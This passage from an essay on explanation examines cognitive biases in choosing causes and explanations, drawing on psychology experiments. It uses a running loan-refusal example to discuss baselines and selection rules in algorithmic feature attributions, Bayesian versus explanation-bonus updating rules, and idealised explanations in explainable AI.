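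Part of the preference is harder to defend. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes a music festival where Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody there realises that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. In one version, the festival has banned smoking. In another, it has banned going topless, and Mark is wearing only underwear. In a third, the organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark has decided not to. A fourth version mentions no rule.

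Participants rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries whenever he broke a rule. Their ratings were higher than in the version without a rule by 1.01 standard deviations for the smoking ban, 0.63 for the dress code and 0.45 for the cap, even though neither the dress code nor the cap had anything to do with the fire. Güver and Kneer then showed other participants two versions side by side, one without a rule and one with a rule. The effect of the smoking ban remained large, at 0.70, but the effects of the dress code and the cap shrank to 0.09 and 0.04. Of those who compared the cap version with the version without a rule, more than 80% gave both the same rating.

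Participants who could compare the stories therefore mostly treated the cap as irrelevant, which suggests that the others made a mistake by their own standards. Güver and Kneer attribute the mistake to a desire to blame rule-breakers. That theory does not easily explain why breaking a rule lowered Billy's ratings when one person was enough to set off the detector, and Icard and colleagues allow that more than one process may be involved. Whatever the mechanism, treating a missing cap as a cause of the fire is a bias, while singling out a match over the oxygen is not.

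Existing beliefs also influence selection. In *The structure and function of explanations*, Lombrozo describes experiments in which children and adults saw evidence that cars of a particular size and colour used less fuel. They attributed the saving to size and disregarded colour, although the evidence did not distinguish between the two. They were more willing to consider colour if the experimenter suggested how it could make a difference, for example by affecting the driver's mood. Disregarding colour was sensible, since size has an obvious connection with fuel use. But Lombrozo warns that relying on existing beliefs in this way perpetuates errors when those beliefs are false.

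The "picky with a purpose" hypothesis is a broader defence of selectivity. According to this hypothesis, explaining things helps people learn because they are choosy about which explanations they look for and accept. Some of the evidence supports it. Participants in the United States read why-questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns, and were most curious about the answers when they expected to learn something new and useful. Others, who read explanations, were most satisfied with those they thought had taught them something useful.

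Those feelings are easy to manipulate. Some participants took a test that supposedly identified which explanations would teach them the most. The experimenters had in fact labelled the explanations "high" or "low" at random, but participants believed they had learned more from the "high" ones and found them more satisfying.

Researchers who measured what people learned found that curiosity was a better guide than satisfaction. People were more curious about questions whose answers were likely to be informative, according to a statistical model of the task. Their satisfaction was only modestly and inconsistently related to their scores on multiple-choice tests or their memory of the explanation. The hypothesis could still be true indirectly, if searching for satisfying explanations leads people to real patterns. But the results suggest a risk in designing explanations by Miller's advice, because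 an applicant may be quite satisfied with a refusal letter and have learned little about why the lender refused.

### Baselines and selection rules in algorithms

The third premise, as worded, does not apply to a program that computes feature attributions, because the program has no moral views and no wish to blame anyone. However, the people who write and configure the program make choices that are not determined by the decision being explained.

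One such choice is the reference profile, or baseline. The income of the applicant with 485 points counted +40 when measured from zero. If accepted applicants receive 50 points for income on average, the same income counts −10 when measured against them. Both figures are correct answers to different contrastive questions. An applicant who saw only one of them would think of their income as a strength or a weakness, depending on which it was.

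The choice can also change which reasons the lender gives. The averages in this table are invented:

| Item | This applicant | Average accepted applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Income | +40 | +50 | −10 |
| Years at current address | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −15 | −45 |
| Existing debt | −45 | −30 | −15 |
| Postcode | −20 | −2 | −18 |
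| **Total** | **485** | **578** | **−93** |

The two largest items against the applicant are missed payments and debt when measured from zero, but missed payments and the postcode when measured from the average accepted applicant. Debt is no longer in the top two because most accepted applicants also have some debt, whereas only one in ten has the postcode penalty.

A baseline of zero depends on how someone happened to design the card, so it isn't neutral. The designer could have started everyone at 610 points and lowered the points for each income level by 50. Every total and decision would be the same, but this applicant's card would show −10 for income. Any baseline is a choice, including the one close to the approval line that Shanklin and colleagues prefer.

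Researchers who build formal models of causation face a similar choice when they include people's preference for unusual causes. The model in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats very normal circumstances as background conditions, while causes are often somewhat unusual. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a modeller can then reject any claim that one thing caused another by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. Psychological findings help narrow the choice, but they do not always leave a single correct ranking.

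After computing the attributions, the program needs a rule for choosing which to report. An obvious rule is to report the largest, but people would choose differently. Suppose 60% of applicants have the 60-point penalty for missed payments, 50% have the 45-point penalty for debt, and 10% have the 20-point penalty for the postcode. For the applicant with 485 points, the two largest penalties are still missed payments and debt.

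The formula of Icard and colleagues gives a different result. It took all three penalties to bring this applicant below 500, just as it took both the match and the oxygen to start the fire. Extended to three causes, the formula gives strengths of 0.93 for the postcode, 0.53 for debt and 0.43 for missed payments, if the penalties occur independently. This ranking is the reverse of the penalties' order by size. A loan officer with the usual human preference would be inclined to mention the postcode first.

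The human preference would not always reveal the postcode's role, though. Another applicant might have 510 points before any deductions for missed payments or postcode. The missed payments alone would lower the score to 450 and the postcode alone would lower it to 490, either of which is enough for a refusal. In cases like this people favour the more common cause, which is the missed payments. The preference would also stop helping if the lender penalised most postcodes, because the penalty would then be as normal as oxygen and people would be less likely to think of it as a cause.

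A program can also use a measure that ignores what is normal. Chockler and Halpern's measure, which Miller describes, gives each cause a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. For the applicant with 485 points, the refusal already depends on each of the three penalties, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. For the other applicant, the missed payments and the postcode each have a responsibility of one half. This measure does not rank the postcode below anything else, but if the letter has room for only two reasons, the lender still needs another way to choose among the first applicant's three penalties.

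### Three meanings of "inherent"

A feature of explanations may be inherent because it is logically unavoidable. An explainer has to select causes when an event has more of them than the explainer can state, and an attribution always needs a baseline. But an omission is a bias only if it departs from the norm for explanations, and not every omission does. People do not expect everyday explanations to be complete, and leaving out irrelevant causes usually improves an explanation.

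"Inherent" can also mean universal among people. Many experiments have found a preference for unusual causes, but Icard and colleagues, Schwenkler and Sievers, and Güver and Kneer all recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and two of the three teams restricted their samples to the United States. Such samples are weak evidence about humanity as a whole. Even a universal tendency might be correctable, since people largely stopped counting the missing cap as a cause once they saw the two stories together.

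Finally, a bias may be built into a method. The rule of reporting the two largest penalties, measured from zero, regularly keeps the postcode out of the lender's letters. The lender has to select some reasons for its letters, but it can change the rule it uses to select them.

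## Preferences for simple, narrow and inherent explanations

People tend to explain a fire by its unusual cause, such as a lit match, rather than by the oxygen around it. It is hard to prove this preference wrong, because no calculation can show which cause better explains the fire. Some other preferences are easier to check. If people know how common each cause is in two competing explanations of the same facts, researchers can use probability theory to calculate the odds between them and count how often people choose the less likely one.

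### One cause or two

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A single disease could have caused both, or two other diseases could have caused one each. If 1% of people have the single disease and 5% have each of the other two, then 0.25% have both of the others (5% of 5%), assuming that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. The single disease is then four times as likely as the pair. But if 20% of people have each of the other two diseases, 4% have both, and the pair is four times as likely as the single disease. A doctor who always chose the explanation with fewer causes would usually be right in the first population and usually wrong in the second.

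Guesses about loan refusals can go wrong in the same way. Suppose again that 60% of a lender's applicants have a penalty for missed payments and 50% have one for debt. If the penalties are independent, 30% of applicants have both. Someone who assumes that a stranger must have been refused a loan because of one rare event, such as a bankruptcy, overlooks this much more common combination.

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested how people choose between explanations. University students imagined that they were doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The invented names made it harder for students to rely on what they knew about real diseases. When Lombrozo asked for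 the most satisfying explanation without saying how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. This was a sensible guess, because one disease is more likely than two if all three are equally common and each affects fewer than half of the aliens.

In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied. In one version, 250 aliens had one and 220 had the other, so about 73 should have had both. In the most extreme version, the numbers were 610 and 620, so about 504 should have had both, ten times as many as had Tritchet's. In a third experiment, 108 other students saw slides of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the numbers. The table shows how many students chose the single disease.

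| Odds, single disease to pair | Chose single disease (numbers) | Chose single disease (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Some later papers say that the pair had to be four times as likely before people would choose it, and others say ten times. Both figures come from this work, but they measure different things. Ten to one was the most extreme ratio Lombrozo tested, and 61% of the students who read the numbers chose the pair at that ratio. Four to one is Lombrozo's estimate of how strongly these students, as a group, favored the single disease before taking the numbers into account, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. They chose as if they had started out 79% confident in the single disease and then adjusted about correctly for the numbers. Fourfold is therefore the better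 summary, although the estimate for students who saw slides was only about two to one. Each version had just 18 readers or 27 viewers, so the individual percentages are rough.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the mistake. Of the students who read the numbers, 69% correctly solved a separate problem that required combining two probabilities, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair. The word "satisfying" does not fully explain it either. When the odds were 2 to 3 and Lombrozo asked for the most *likely* explanation, 46% still chose the single disease. Stating the missing number helped most. When the students read that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, even though the question again asked for the most satisfying explanation.

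Choosing an explanation also seems to have affected what students remembered. After choosing, those who had seen slides estimated how common each disease was. In the two versions where the pair was clearly more likely, students who had chosen Tritchet's syndrome put its frequency at 19% and 29% on average. Those who had chosen the pair put it at 8% and 10%, much closer to the true figure of just under 7%. Lombrozo thinks it unlikely that students chose Tritchet's because they had already overestimated it, since the overestimates should then have appeared in every version, not only these two. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether people explained before or after estimating, and concluded that committing to a simple but unlikely explanation distorts memory. A doctor with this bias would then overestimate how common the disease is when diagnosing the next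 patient.

### What people count as simple

Pacer and Lombrozo also asked what makes an explanation simple. Suppose someone is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. The insomnia and poor appetite may have arisen separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation that includes depression has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only the depression unexplained.

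In a version of this problem with alien diseases, 83% of participants chose the longer explanation. In a comparison case, both explanations left one cause unexplained, and 44% chose the longer one. People therefore seem to object to unexplained causes more than to long explanations. Only 36 participants' answers were usable because nearly half of those recruited failed checks of whether they understood the instructions. But a second experiment, with 291 people, gave similar results even though participants saw how often the diseases occurred together. As a group, they chose as if they had started out 69% confident in the explanation with fewer unexplained causes.

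This preference is often reasonable. If an applicant missed payments and ran up debt, a lost job could explain why both problems appeared together. The preference becomes a bias when people still overrate the shared cause after seeing how often the problems occur without it.

People also use simplicity as a substitute for difficult calculations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, gave 233 American adults problems like Treda's. Participants estimated how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. Some participants also rated how probable each explanation was, from 0 to 100, while others rated how satisfying it was. Even after the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the single disease had an advantage of about 28 points on both ratings. In a second study, participants received the figures instead of estimating them. This brought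 their probability ratings closer to the evidence, reducing the single disease's advantage to 13 points, but its advantage in satisfaction was still 24.

### Causes that are absent

Part of the remaining error arises because people overlook absent causes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, describe a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would cause only the first and a winding malfunction only the second. They asked people to compare two explanations, each explicitly ruling out the other causes. One was misplaced spring-plugs without worn gears or a winding malfunction. The other was worn gears and a winding malfunction without misplaced spring-plugs.

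Which explanation is more likely depends on how common the defects are:

| Clocks with each defect | Spring-plugs only | Gears and winding only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

If most clocks have each defect, it is unusual for a clock to lack any given one. The spring-plug explanation requires two defects to be absent, while the explanation with the other two defects requires only one to be absent, so the latter is four times as likely. Someone who ignored the absent defects would compare 80% for the spring-plugs with 64% for the other two defects, and would wrongly prefer the spring-plugs.

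Many participants preferred the single cause even when they should have preferred the pair. On a scale from 5 (completely preferring the single cause) to −5 (completely preferring the pair), the average was 1.84 when the defects were rare. When the defects were common, it should have been about −1.84 but was 1.13. Among the 96 people whose pattern of answers the researchers could classify, 43% preferred the single cause in both situations, and only 14% correctly switched to the pair when the defects were common.

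Another experiment made the absences harder to overlook. In one version, a factory has one machine that uses 100 watts and two that use 50 watts each, and the total in use is 100 watts. Either the large machine is on or both of the small ones are. People preferred the large machine by 2.52 points when each machine was on 20% of the time, but preferred the small ones by only 0.90 points when each was on 80% of the time. In another version, the machines were never off but had a low-power mode that used a few watts. The two preferences were then nearly equal in strength, at 2.19 points for the large machine and 1.89 for the small ones. People evidently took a machine's other state into account more readily when it had a name and used some power. Both explanations also now mentioned three active machines, so removing the difference in simplicity may have helped too.

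People do not always prefer simpler explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite several studies in which people preferred the more complex explanation, and many of those studies used more natural explanations than these puzzles. This preference can be reasonable, for example when several risk factors each increase the chance of a disease.

### Explanations with fewer unverified predictions

A puzzle in *The latent scope bias*, by Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues, has two murder suspects, Plum and Mustard. If Plum did it, there will be a dent in the candlestick, mud on the carpet and a file missing from the library. If Mustard did it, there will be a dent and mud, but that would not explain a missing file. The candlestick has a dent, and nobody knows whether there is mud on the carpet or a file missing.

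If the suspects were equally likely at the start, they still are. Out of 200 such murders, Plum would have committed 100 and Mustard 100, and all 200 candlesticks would be dented. But in many experiments people have favoured suspects like Mustard. Psychologists call an explanation's unverified predictions its latent scope, and they call the preference for explanations with fewer such predictions the narrow latent scope bias.

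In 2016 the psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues suggested that people guess what the missing evidence would show. Files rarely go missing, so people assume that this one has not, which would clear Plum. They are wrong to use the general rate of missing files, because once it is certain that either Plum or Mustard is guilty, and each is equally likely, the chance that Plum took the file is 50%, however rare such thefts are elsewhere.

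In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) argued that many of the apparent mistakes were sensible answers to badly designed questions. One earlier experiment described the Tokolo tribe, half of whom are hunters and half spear fishermen. All carry spears, but the fishermen also carry nets. Participants meet a tribesman with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. When Stephan repeated the experiment and made people choose between the two groups, 80% chose "hunter". Yet when participants could explain in their own words, 32% clearly said that both answers were equally likely. Others pointed out that they would probably have noticed a net.

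Stephan then gave new participants a scale with a midpoint for "equally likely". Only 24% now favoured the hunter, and 74% gave the correct answer. In another version, every tribesman wore a feathered headdress and the fishermen also had a golden molar, which is much harder to see than a net. In that version, 93% chose the hunter when forced to choose, but nobody favoured him on the scale.

Khemlani and colleagues replied in 2024 with two new experiments that avoided both the forced choice and the scale. They asked 187 people to write down, in their own words, the best explanation of a patient's symptoms when some possible symptoms were unconfirmed. One group gave the most satisfying explanation and the other the most likely. The researchers then classified the answers:

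| Answer | Most satisfying | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unverified predictions | 55% | 62% |
| No commitment | 37% | 32% |
| More unverified predictions | 8% | 6% |

These results answer the objection that researchers had forced people to choose, but not the objection about the net, because participants weren't told why the other symptoms were unconfirmed. A doctor who recorded one symptom would probably have noticed an obvious second one, so participants could reasonably infer that it was absent. Answers in words also don't show whether a participant thought the chances were 51% or 95%.

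Experiments that gave people a good reason for the gap in the evidence provide better evidence of a real mistake. The review of 44 studies by Khemlani and colleagues includes one in which a laboratory had fallen behind with its tests and another, with four- and five-year-olds, in which part of a toy machine was covered. Both found the bias. Stephan's final experiment, which hid the relevant feature and let people answer that the odds were even, found the bias only when the feature was generally rare, as Johnson's theory predicts.

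Some people therefore do make the mistake, but far fewer than the 80% and 93% who appeared to in the forced choices. Khemlani and colleagues accept that a minority of participants produced the effect in most of Stephan's experiments. They defend forced choices because real decisions often require them, as when a doctor must treat one disease or another. Someone who must choose between two equally likely explanations isn't wrong to pick either. But if thousands of doctors or loan officers all break ties in the same direction, a slight preference could produce a large and consistent error.

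### Inherent properties

People also tend to explain things by their inherent features and neglect their history or surroundings. Cimpian and Salomon (2014), in *The Inherence Heuristic*, proposed that this happens because inherent features are easier to recall. Someone who wonders why people drink orange juice at breakfast quickly recalls facts about the juice, such as its sharp taste, and uses them to build an explanation. They are less likely to recall the custom's history, such as the advertising campaigns of American citrus growers.

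The answer about taste may be partly true. The mistake is to conclude that the custom must exist because of the nature of the juice, without considering any other explanation. In Antony's example, someone makes the same mistake by attributing the scarcity of women scientists at Harvard to what women want. Someone who learns that people in a certain postcode often default on loans may likewise blame their character and overlook the closure of a local factory.

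Horne and colleagues found that scientists' early explanations, both historical and present-day, also leaned towards inherent properties, so scientific training evidently does not remove the tendency. Starting with such properties is often reasonable, since a scientist can usually examine an object more easily than its history, and many correct explanations cite inherent properties. The tendency causes errors when people stop looking after the first explanation that comes to mind.

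### Rules and exceptions

Trying to explain something can also change what people learn about it. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed people eight robots of two kinds. Body shape was easy to notice but matched the robot's kind in only six cases, while the less obvious shape of the feet matched in all eight. People who tried to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely.

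However, those who described the robots remembered more of their individual details. Williams and Lombrozo concluded that explaining leads people to look for a pattern that covers many cases, which helps if such a pattern exists.

The same habit can be harmful when the obvious pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked participants to learn to categorize vehicles in one experiment and people in another. A broad pattern fitted most of the items but not all, so participants had to remember individual cases to get everything right. Those who explained the categories as they went along learned less well than those who did not, because they kept looking for a general rule.

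Both papers support the view that explaining leads people to look for a general rule, but they differ in whether this helps with the material studied. A new loan officer who tries to explain each past decision might work out a lender's real policy sooner than one who memorises files. But if the lender had made many exceptions, the same officer might settle on a neat rule and misjudge the applicants it doesn't fit.

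### Mistakes and reasonable guesses

Whether a preference is a mistake depends largely on what people know when they apply it. It was reasonable for students to guess one disease when they didn't know how common each disease was. It was a mistake when they knew the pair was ten times as likely, at least if they took the most satisfying explanation to be the true one. Inferring that a tribesman has no net is reasonable if the reason is that a net would be easy to see, but not if the reason is that most people in the world don't carry one. Ignoring absent causes is an error if the explanation explicitly includes them, as with the museum clock.

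Inherent explanations and broad rules are harder to classify as errors, because nobody can calculate the odds that people drink orange juice at breakfast because of its taste, or that a pattern will hold for the next vehicle. Both are reasonable starting points. They become errors when people keep them despite contrary evidence, such as an advertising campaign for orange juice or a vehicle that doesn't fit the pattern.

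Even when the odds are known, agreement with probability theory at every step may not be the only standard worth applying. In some simulations, a learner who gives extra weight to good explanations reaches the truth sooner than one who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

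## When a biased explanation is more accurate or more instructive

Departing from a norm of reasoning sometimes leads to better answers than following it. The simplest examples come from statistics, where we can calculate how much error a bias adds and how much it removes.

### Accepting bias to reduce error

Suppose a lender wants to know how often florists default on loans. The true rate is 7%, but the lender has records of only about 70 loans to florists. One analyst uses the default rate in those records. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many sets of 70 loans, but with any single set it would typically miss by about 3 percentage points. Another analyst knows that 10% of all borrowers default, and takes a weighted average of the two rates, with two-thirds of the weight on the rate for all borrowers and one-third on the rate in the florists' records.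 This estimate averages 9%, 2 points too high, but it typically varies by only 1 point from one set of records to another.

Statisticians divide the error of any such method into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between a method's average answer and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between the method's answers and their average. Noise is variation that no method could predict. It adds the same amount to every method's error, so it doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

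| Records | Florists only | Mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 loans | 0² + 9 = 9 | 2² + 1 = 5 |
| About 280 loans | 0² + 2.25 = 2.25 | 2² + 0.25 = 4.25 |

With 70 loans, the biased estimate has the smaller error. With 280 loans, both variances fall to a quarter but the bias stays the same, so the unbiased estimate has the smaller error. The two errors are equal at about 140 loans. Even when the biased estimate is more accurate, it makes florists look riskier than they are, and a florist could reasonably object to that.

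Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the same formula to defend human rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as "take-the-best". To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule checks clues one at a time, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the clue that has most often been right. As soon as a clue favours one city, they choose that city and ignore the remaining clues.

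In 20 prediction tasks, take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the cases used to build it better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. In the city task, take-the-best also beat several machine-learning methods of the time. Other simple rules have done well too. One study compared the rule of dividing money equally among investment options with 14 sophisticated methods that used ten years of stock data, and none of the 14 consistently earned more.

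Flexible methods do worse in these tests because they fit chance features of the sample along with the real pattern. Explanations can fail in the same way. Someone who has seen 20 of a lender's decisions could devise a complicated account of its policy that fits all 20, partly by coincidence. The cruder explanation that the lender refuses people who have missed payments might predict the next decision better.

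Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. They expect simple heuristics to do best when observations are few and noisy, because variance then causes most of the error.

Their own analysis complicates the claim that the benefit comes from bias. They compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that allows for overlap between clues, in two artificial environments where they knew the right answers. Take-the-best did better in one environment and worse in the other. It had no statistical bias in either, and almost all of the difference came from variance. Take-the-best is biased in the psychologist's sense, because it breaks a norm of reasoning, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should use all the available evidence. But these results do not show that systematic error made its answers better.

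The direction of a bias also matters. If the second analyst had mixed in the default rate of a much riskier trade, say 19%, the estimate would have been 8 points too high on average, with an expected squared error of 65. Waters and Honenberger point out that a badly chosen bias can add more error than it removes, and that a method with the same low variance and less bias would be better still. In this argument, bias is worth accepting for the stability it brings, but a person needs some evidence to know which bias to accept.

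The argument also does not justify some mistakes people make in experiments. The students who preferred one alien disease to a more likely pair knew exactly how many aliens had each disease. They had no sampling error to reduce, so their preference for simplicity could only make them less accurate.

### A bonus for the best explanation

People often conclude that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. This is called inference to the best explanation, and Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* traces the name to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Some philosophers have turned this kind of inference into a rule for revising probabilities that competes with Bayes' rule.

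Bayes' rule takes the current probability of each hypothesis and multiplies it by how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Douven (2019), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, defends a rule that adds a bonus before the rescaling:

new probability of H = (probability of H × probability of the evidence if H is true + bonus) ÷ (the sum of the same expression for every hypothesis)

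The hypothesis that best explains the evidence so far receives a fixed bonus, and the others receive none. When the bonus is zero, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a coin's fixed chance of landing heads could be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and all eleven hypotheses are equally likely at first. The best explanation is the hypothesis closest to the observed proportion of heads. If the first toss is heads, that is the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. Bayes' rule raises its probability from 9% to 18%, while Bayes' rule with a bonus of 0.05 for the best explanation raises it to 26%. After 32 heads in 99 tosses, the bonus goes to the 30% hypothesis.

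Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each kind of coin and recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 90%. The bonus rule most often passed 90% at around the 100th toss, whatever the coin, while Bayes' rule usually took considerably longer. With a coin that always landed heads, the bonus rule was nine tosses faster. Douven also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a learner's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The bonus rule scored slightly worse for most coins, but the differences were not statistically significant.

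The extra speed comes from bolder guesses, many of them wrong. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about 25% of the time, so the bonus goes to a false hypothesis in the other 75%. Speed alone is also a poor test of a rule. Someone could wait for ten tosses and then become permanently certain of whatever proportion of heads they had seen. When this rule was right, it would nearly always be right sooner than the other two, but with a fair coin it would be wrong about 75% of the time.

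Douven simulated intensive-care doctors to find out whether speed makes up for the errors. Each patient had a condition that a series of test results gradually revealed, and their risk of death rose with time. The right treatment lowered the risk and a wrong one raised it. Doctors treated a patient as soon as they were 90% sure of a diagnosis. Each doctor used Bayes' rule, the bonus rule, or one of two graded rules that favour each hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence. After every 100 patients, the simulation kept the half of the doctors whose patients had the best survival rates and added a copy of each.

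After 100 rounds, no doctors who used Bayes' rule remained in any of the 100 simulations. Users of the bonus rule were the most numerous, and their patients had an average survival rate of 87.3%, compared with 87.1% and 87.2% for users of the graded rules. But the bonus rule's success depended on the size of the bonus. At the start, when bonuses averaged about 0.125, users of this rule did worst of all and died out in some simulations. The successful users had bonuses of only about 0.01.

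The 90% threshold probably explains much of this result. It makes little sense to require the same certainty for a stable patient as for one who is rapidly getting worse. A doctor who knew how quickly patients decline could use Bayes' rule and decide when to act by weighing the danger of waiting against the danger of a mistake. On average, that doctor's patients would do at least as well as anyone else's, because in the simulation every condition was as likely as the doctors first assumed. The bonus seems to have helped by making up for excessive caution. This benefit may still matter in practice, since Douven cites evidence that real physicians treat patients once the probability of disease passes a threshold.

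### The argument from betting

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen outlined the bonus rule in 1989 in order to reject it. He objected that anyone who follows it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands tails two times in three. A ticket pays £120 if the next toss shows the side that the coin favours. The chance of that is two-thirds, so a fair price is £80. Now suppose the toss lands heads. The ticket pays if the coin favours heads, which by Bayes' rule has a probability of two-thirds, so the ticket is still worth £80. With a bonus of one-sixth, chosen to be large so that the numbers are round, the probability becomes (1/3 + 1/6) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6), or three-quarters, and the ticket seems to be worth £90. The same happens with tails. Someone who follows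 the bonus rule would therefore sell the ticket for £80 before the toss and buy it back for £90 afterwards, losing £10 whichever way the coin lands.

Douven replies that a foreseeable cost is not always a reason to avoid something. People eat in restaurants knowing they will have to pay, because they get a meal in return. A person could also look ahead and decline to sell the ticket. These are fair replies to an argument about one contrived series of bets.

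Bayesians have a stronger argument, which does not depend on a bookmaker. If expected accuracy is calculated from a person's present probabilities, no other way of revising them does better than Bayes' rule. Douven objects that expected accuracy is not actual accuracy, and that people calculate it from the beliefs they are about to revise. But someone who has to choose a rule in advance has no better beliefs to use. In the coin simulations, if each proportion is equally likely, Bayes' rule is certain to have the best average Brier score in the long run. Any advantage of the bonus rule must therefore relate to some other goal, such as being mostly right in the short term, which Lombrozo mentions. A rule can achieve that goal and still have a worse average score if its occasional mistakes are large.

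Bayes' rule can favour good explanations without any added bonus for explanatory quality. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. This result is certain if the coin always lands heads. It has a probability of only about 20% under a looser hypothesis, that the proportion of heads is equally likely to be any of eleven values from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, because most of those proportions would rarely produce five heads. Bayes' rule therefore favours the more specific hypothesis by about five to one. Lombrozo describes this as one way that probability theory itself gives simpler, less flexible hypotheses an advantage.

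People appear to give explanations extra weight. In an experiment by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants knew the contents of two urns and watched someone draw ten balls from one of them, but weren't told which. After each draw, they rated how well each urn would explain the balls so far and how likely it was that the balls came from a particular urn. Their explanation ratings helped predict their probability judgments, even after the researchers accounted for the correct probabilities. In a later analysis, participants who gave more weight to the explanations tended to be more accurate. This may be because people in such tasks often revise their beliefs too little, so the extra weight moves them closer to the right answer.

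### Uncertain evidence

Real evidence is often less clear than the result of a coin toss. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert simulated two learners watching coin tosses in a dim room, where they might be only 80% sure that a coin had landed heads. One used Jeffrey's rule, the standard extension of Bayes' rule to such cases, which averages the beliefs the learner would hold after heads and after tails, weighted by how likely each outcome seems. The other did the same but added a bonus of 0.1 for the best explanation. The table shows which hypothesis first passed 95% in 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses.

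| First hypothesis to pass 95% | Jeffrey's rule | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 16% | 49% |
| A false one | 24% | 30% |
| None | 60% | 20% |

The bonus also led to far better Brier scores in the long run. After 1,000 tosses the average was 0.02, compared with 1.06 for Jeffrey's rule, whose score had worsened as the evidence accumulated.

In another version, the learners knew that most of the available coins were fair or nearly so. The first hypothesis to pass 95% was false in 47% of simulations with the bonus and in only 3% with Jeffrey's rule. The learner with the bonus usually recovered, and after 1,000 tosses it was again much more accurate. Trpin and Pellert conclude that the bonus suits situations with abundant evidence but can mislead people who have only a few observations.

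However, the set-up favours the bonus. The dim light made the learners unsure, but a learner who was 80% sure of a result was always right about it. People who are 80% sure should be wrong one time in five, so a coin that always landed heads should seem to them to land tails in a fifth of the tosses. The simulated learner awarded its bonus by counting the results that seemed more likely, so in effect it had a perfect record of the tosses. The learner with Jeffrey's rule took the 80% at face value each time. After about 15 tosses of a coin that always landed heads, it expected heads 80% of the time and stopped learning. The simulations show a problem with applying Jeffrey's rule this way, but they are only weak evidence that good explanations deserve a bonus.

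### Falsehoods that help people understand

An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Lombrozo describes a study in which eighth-grade students read a text about blood circulation. Some explained it to themselves as they read, and others read it twice. Those who explained it did better on a later test, even though their explanations were often wrong. Michelene Chi, who led the research, suggested that putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to notice and correct. The students could notice and correct their mistakes because they still had the text in front of them.

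Scientists even use explanations they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, although real molecules have size and do attract. The resulting error is tiny for air under ordinary conditions, and the simplification makes it easy to see how pressure depends on temperature and volume. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Elgin argues that they contribute to understanding by highlighting features the model shares with the world, and that scientists need not regard them as temporary substitutes for the full truth.

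Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that a stand-in model works differently from the original and so can only rationalise its decisions. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet people still learn from them. A stand-in that ignores minor factors could likewise help someone understand the main pattern in a system's decisions.

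This is a good answer to the claim that stand-ins can never explain anything. But chemists know what the ideal gas law leaves out and that it fails when a gas is close to becoming a liquid. A loan applicant given an explanation based on a stand-in usually doesn't know what it leaves out or when it fails.

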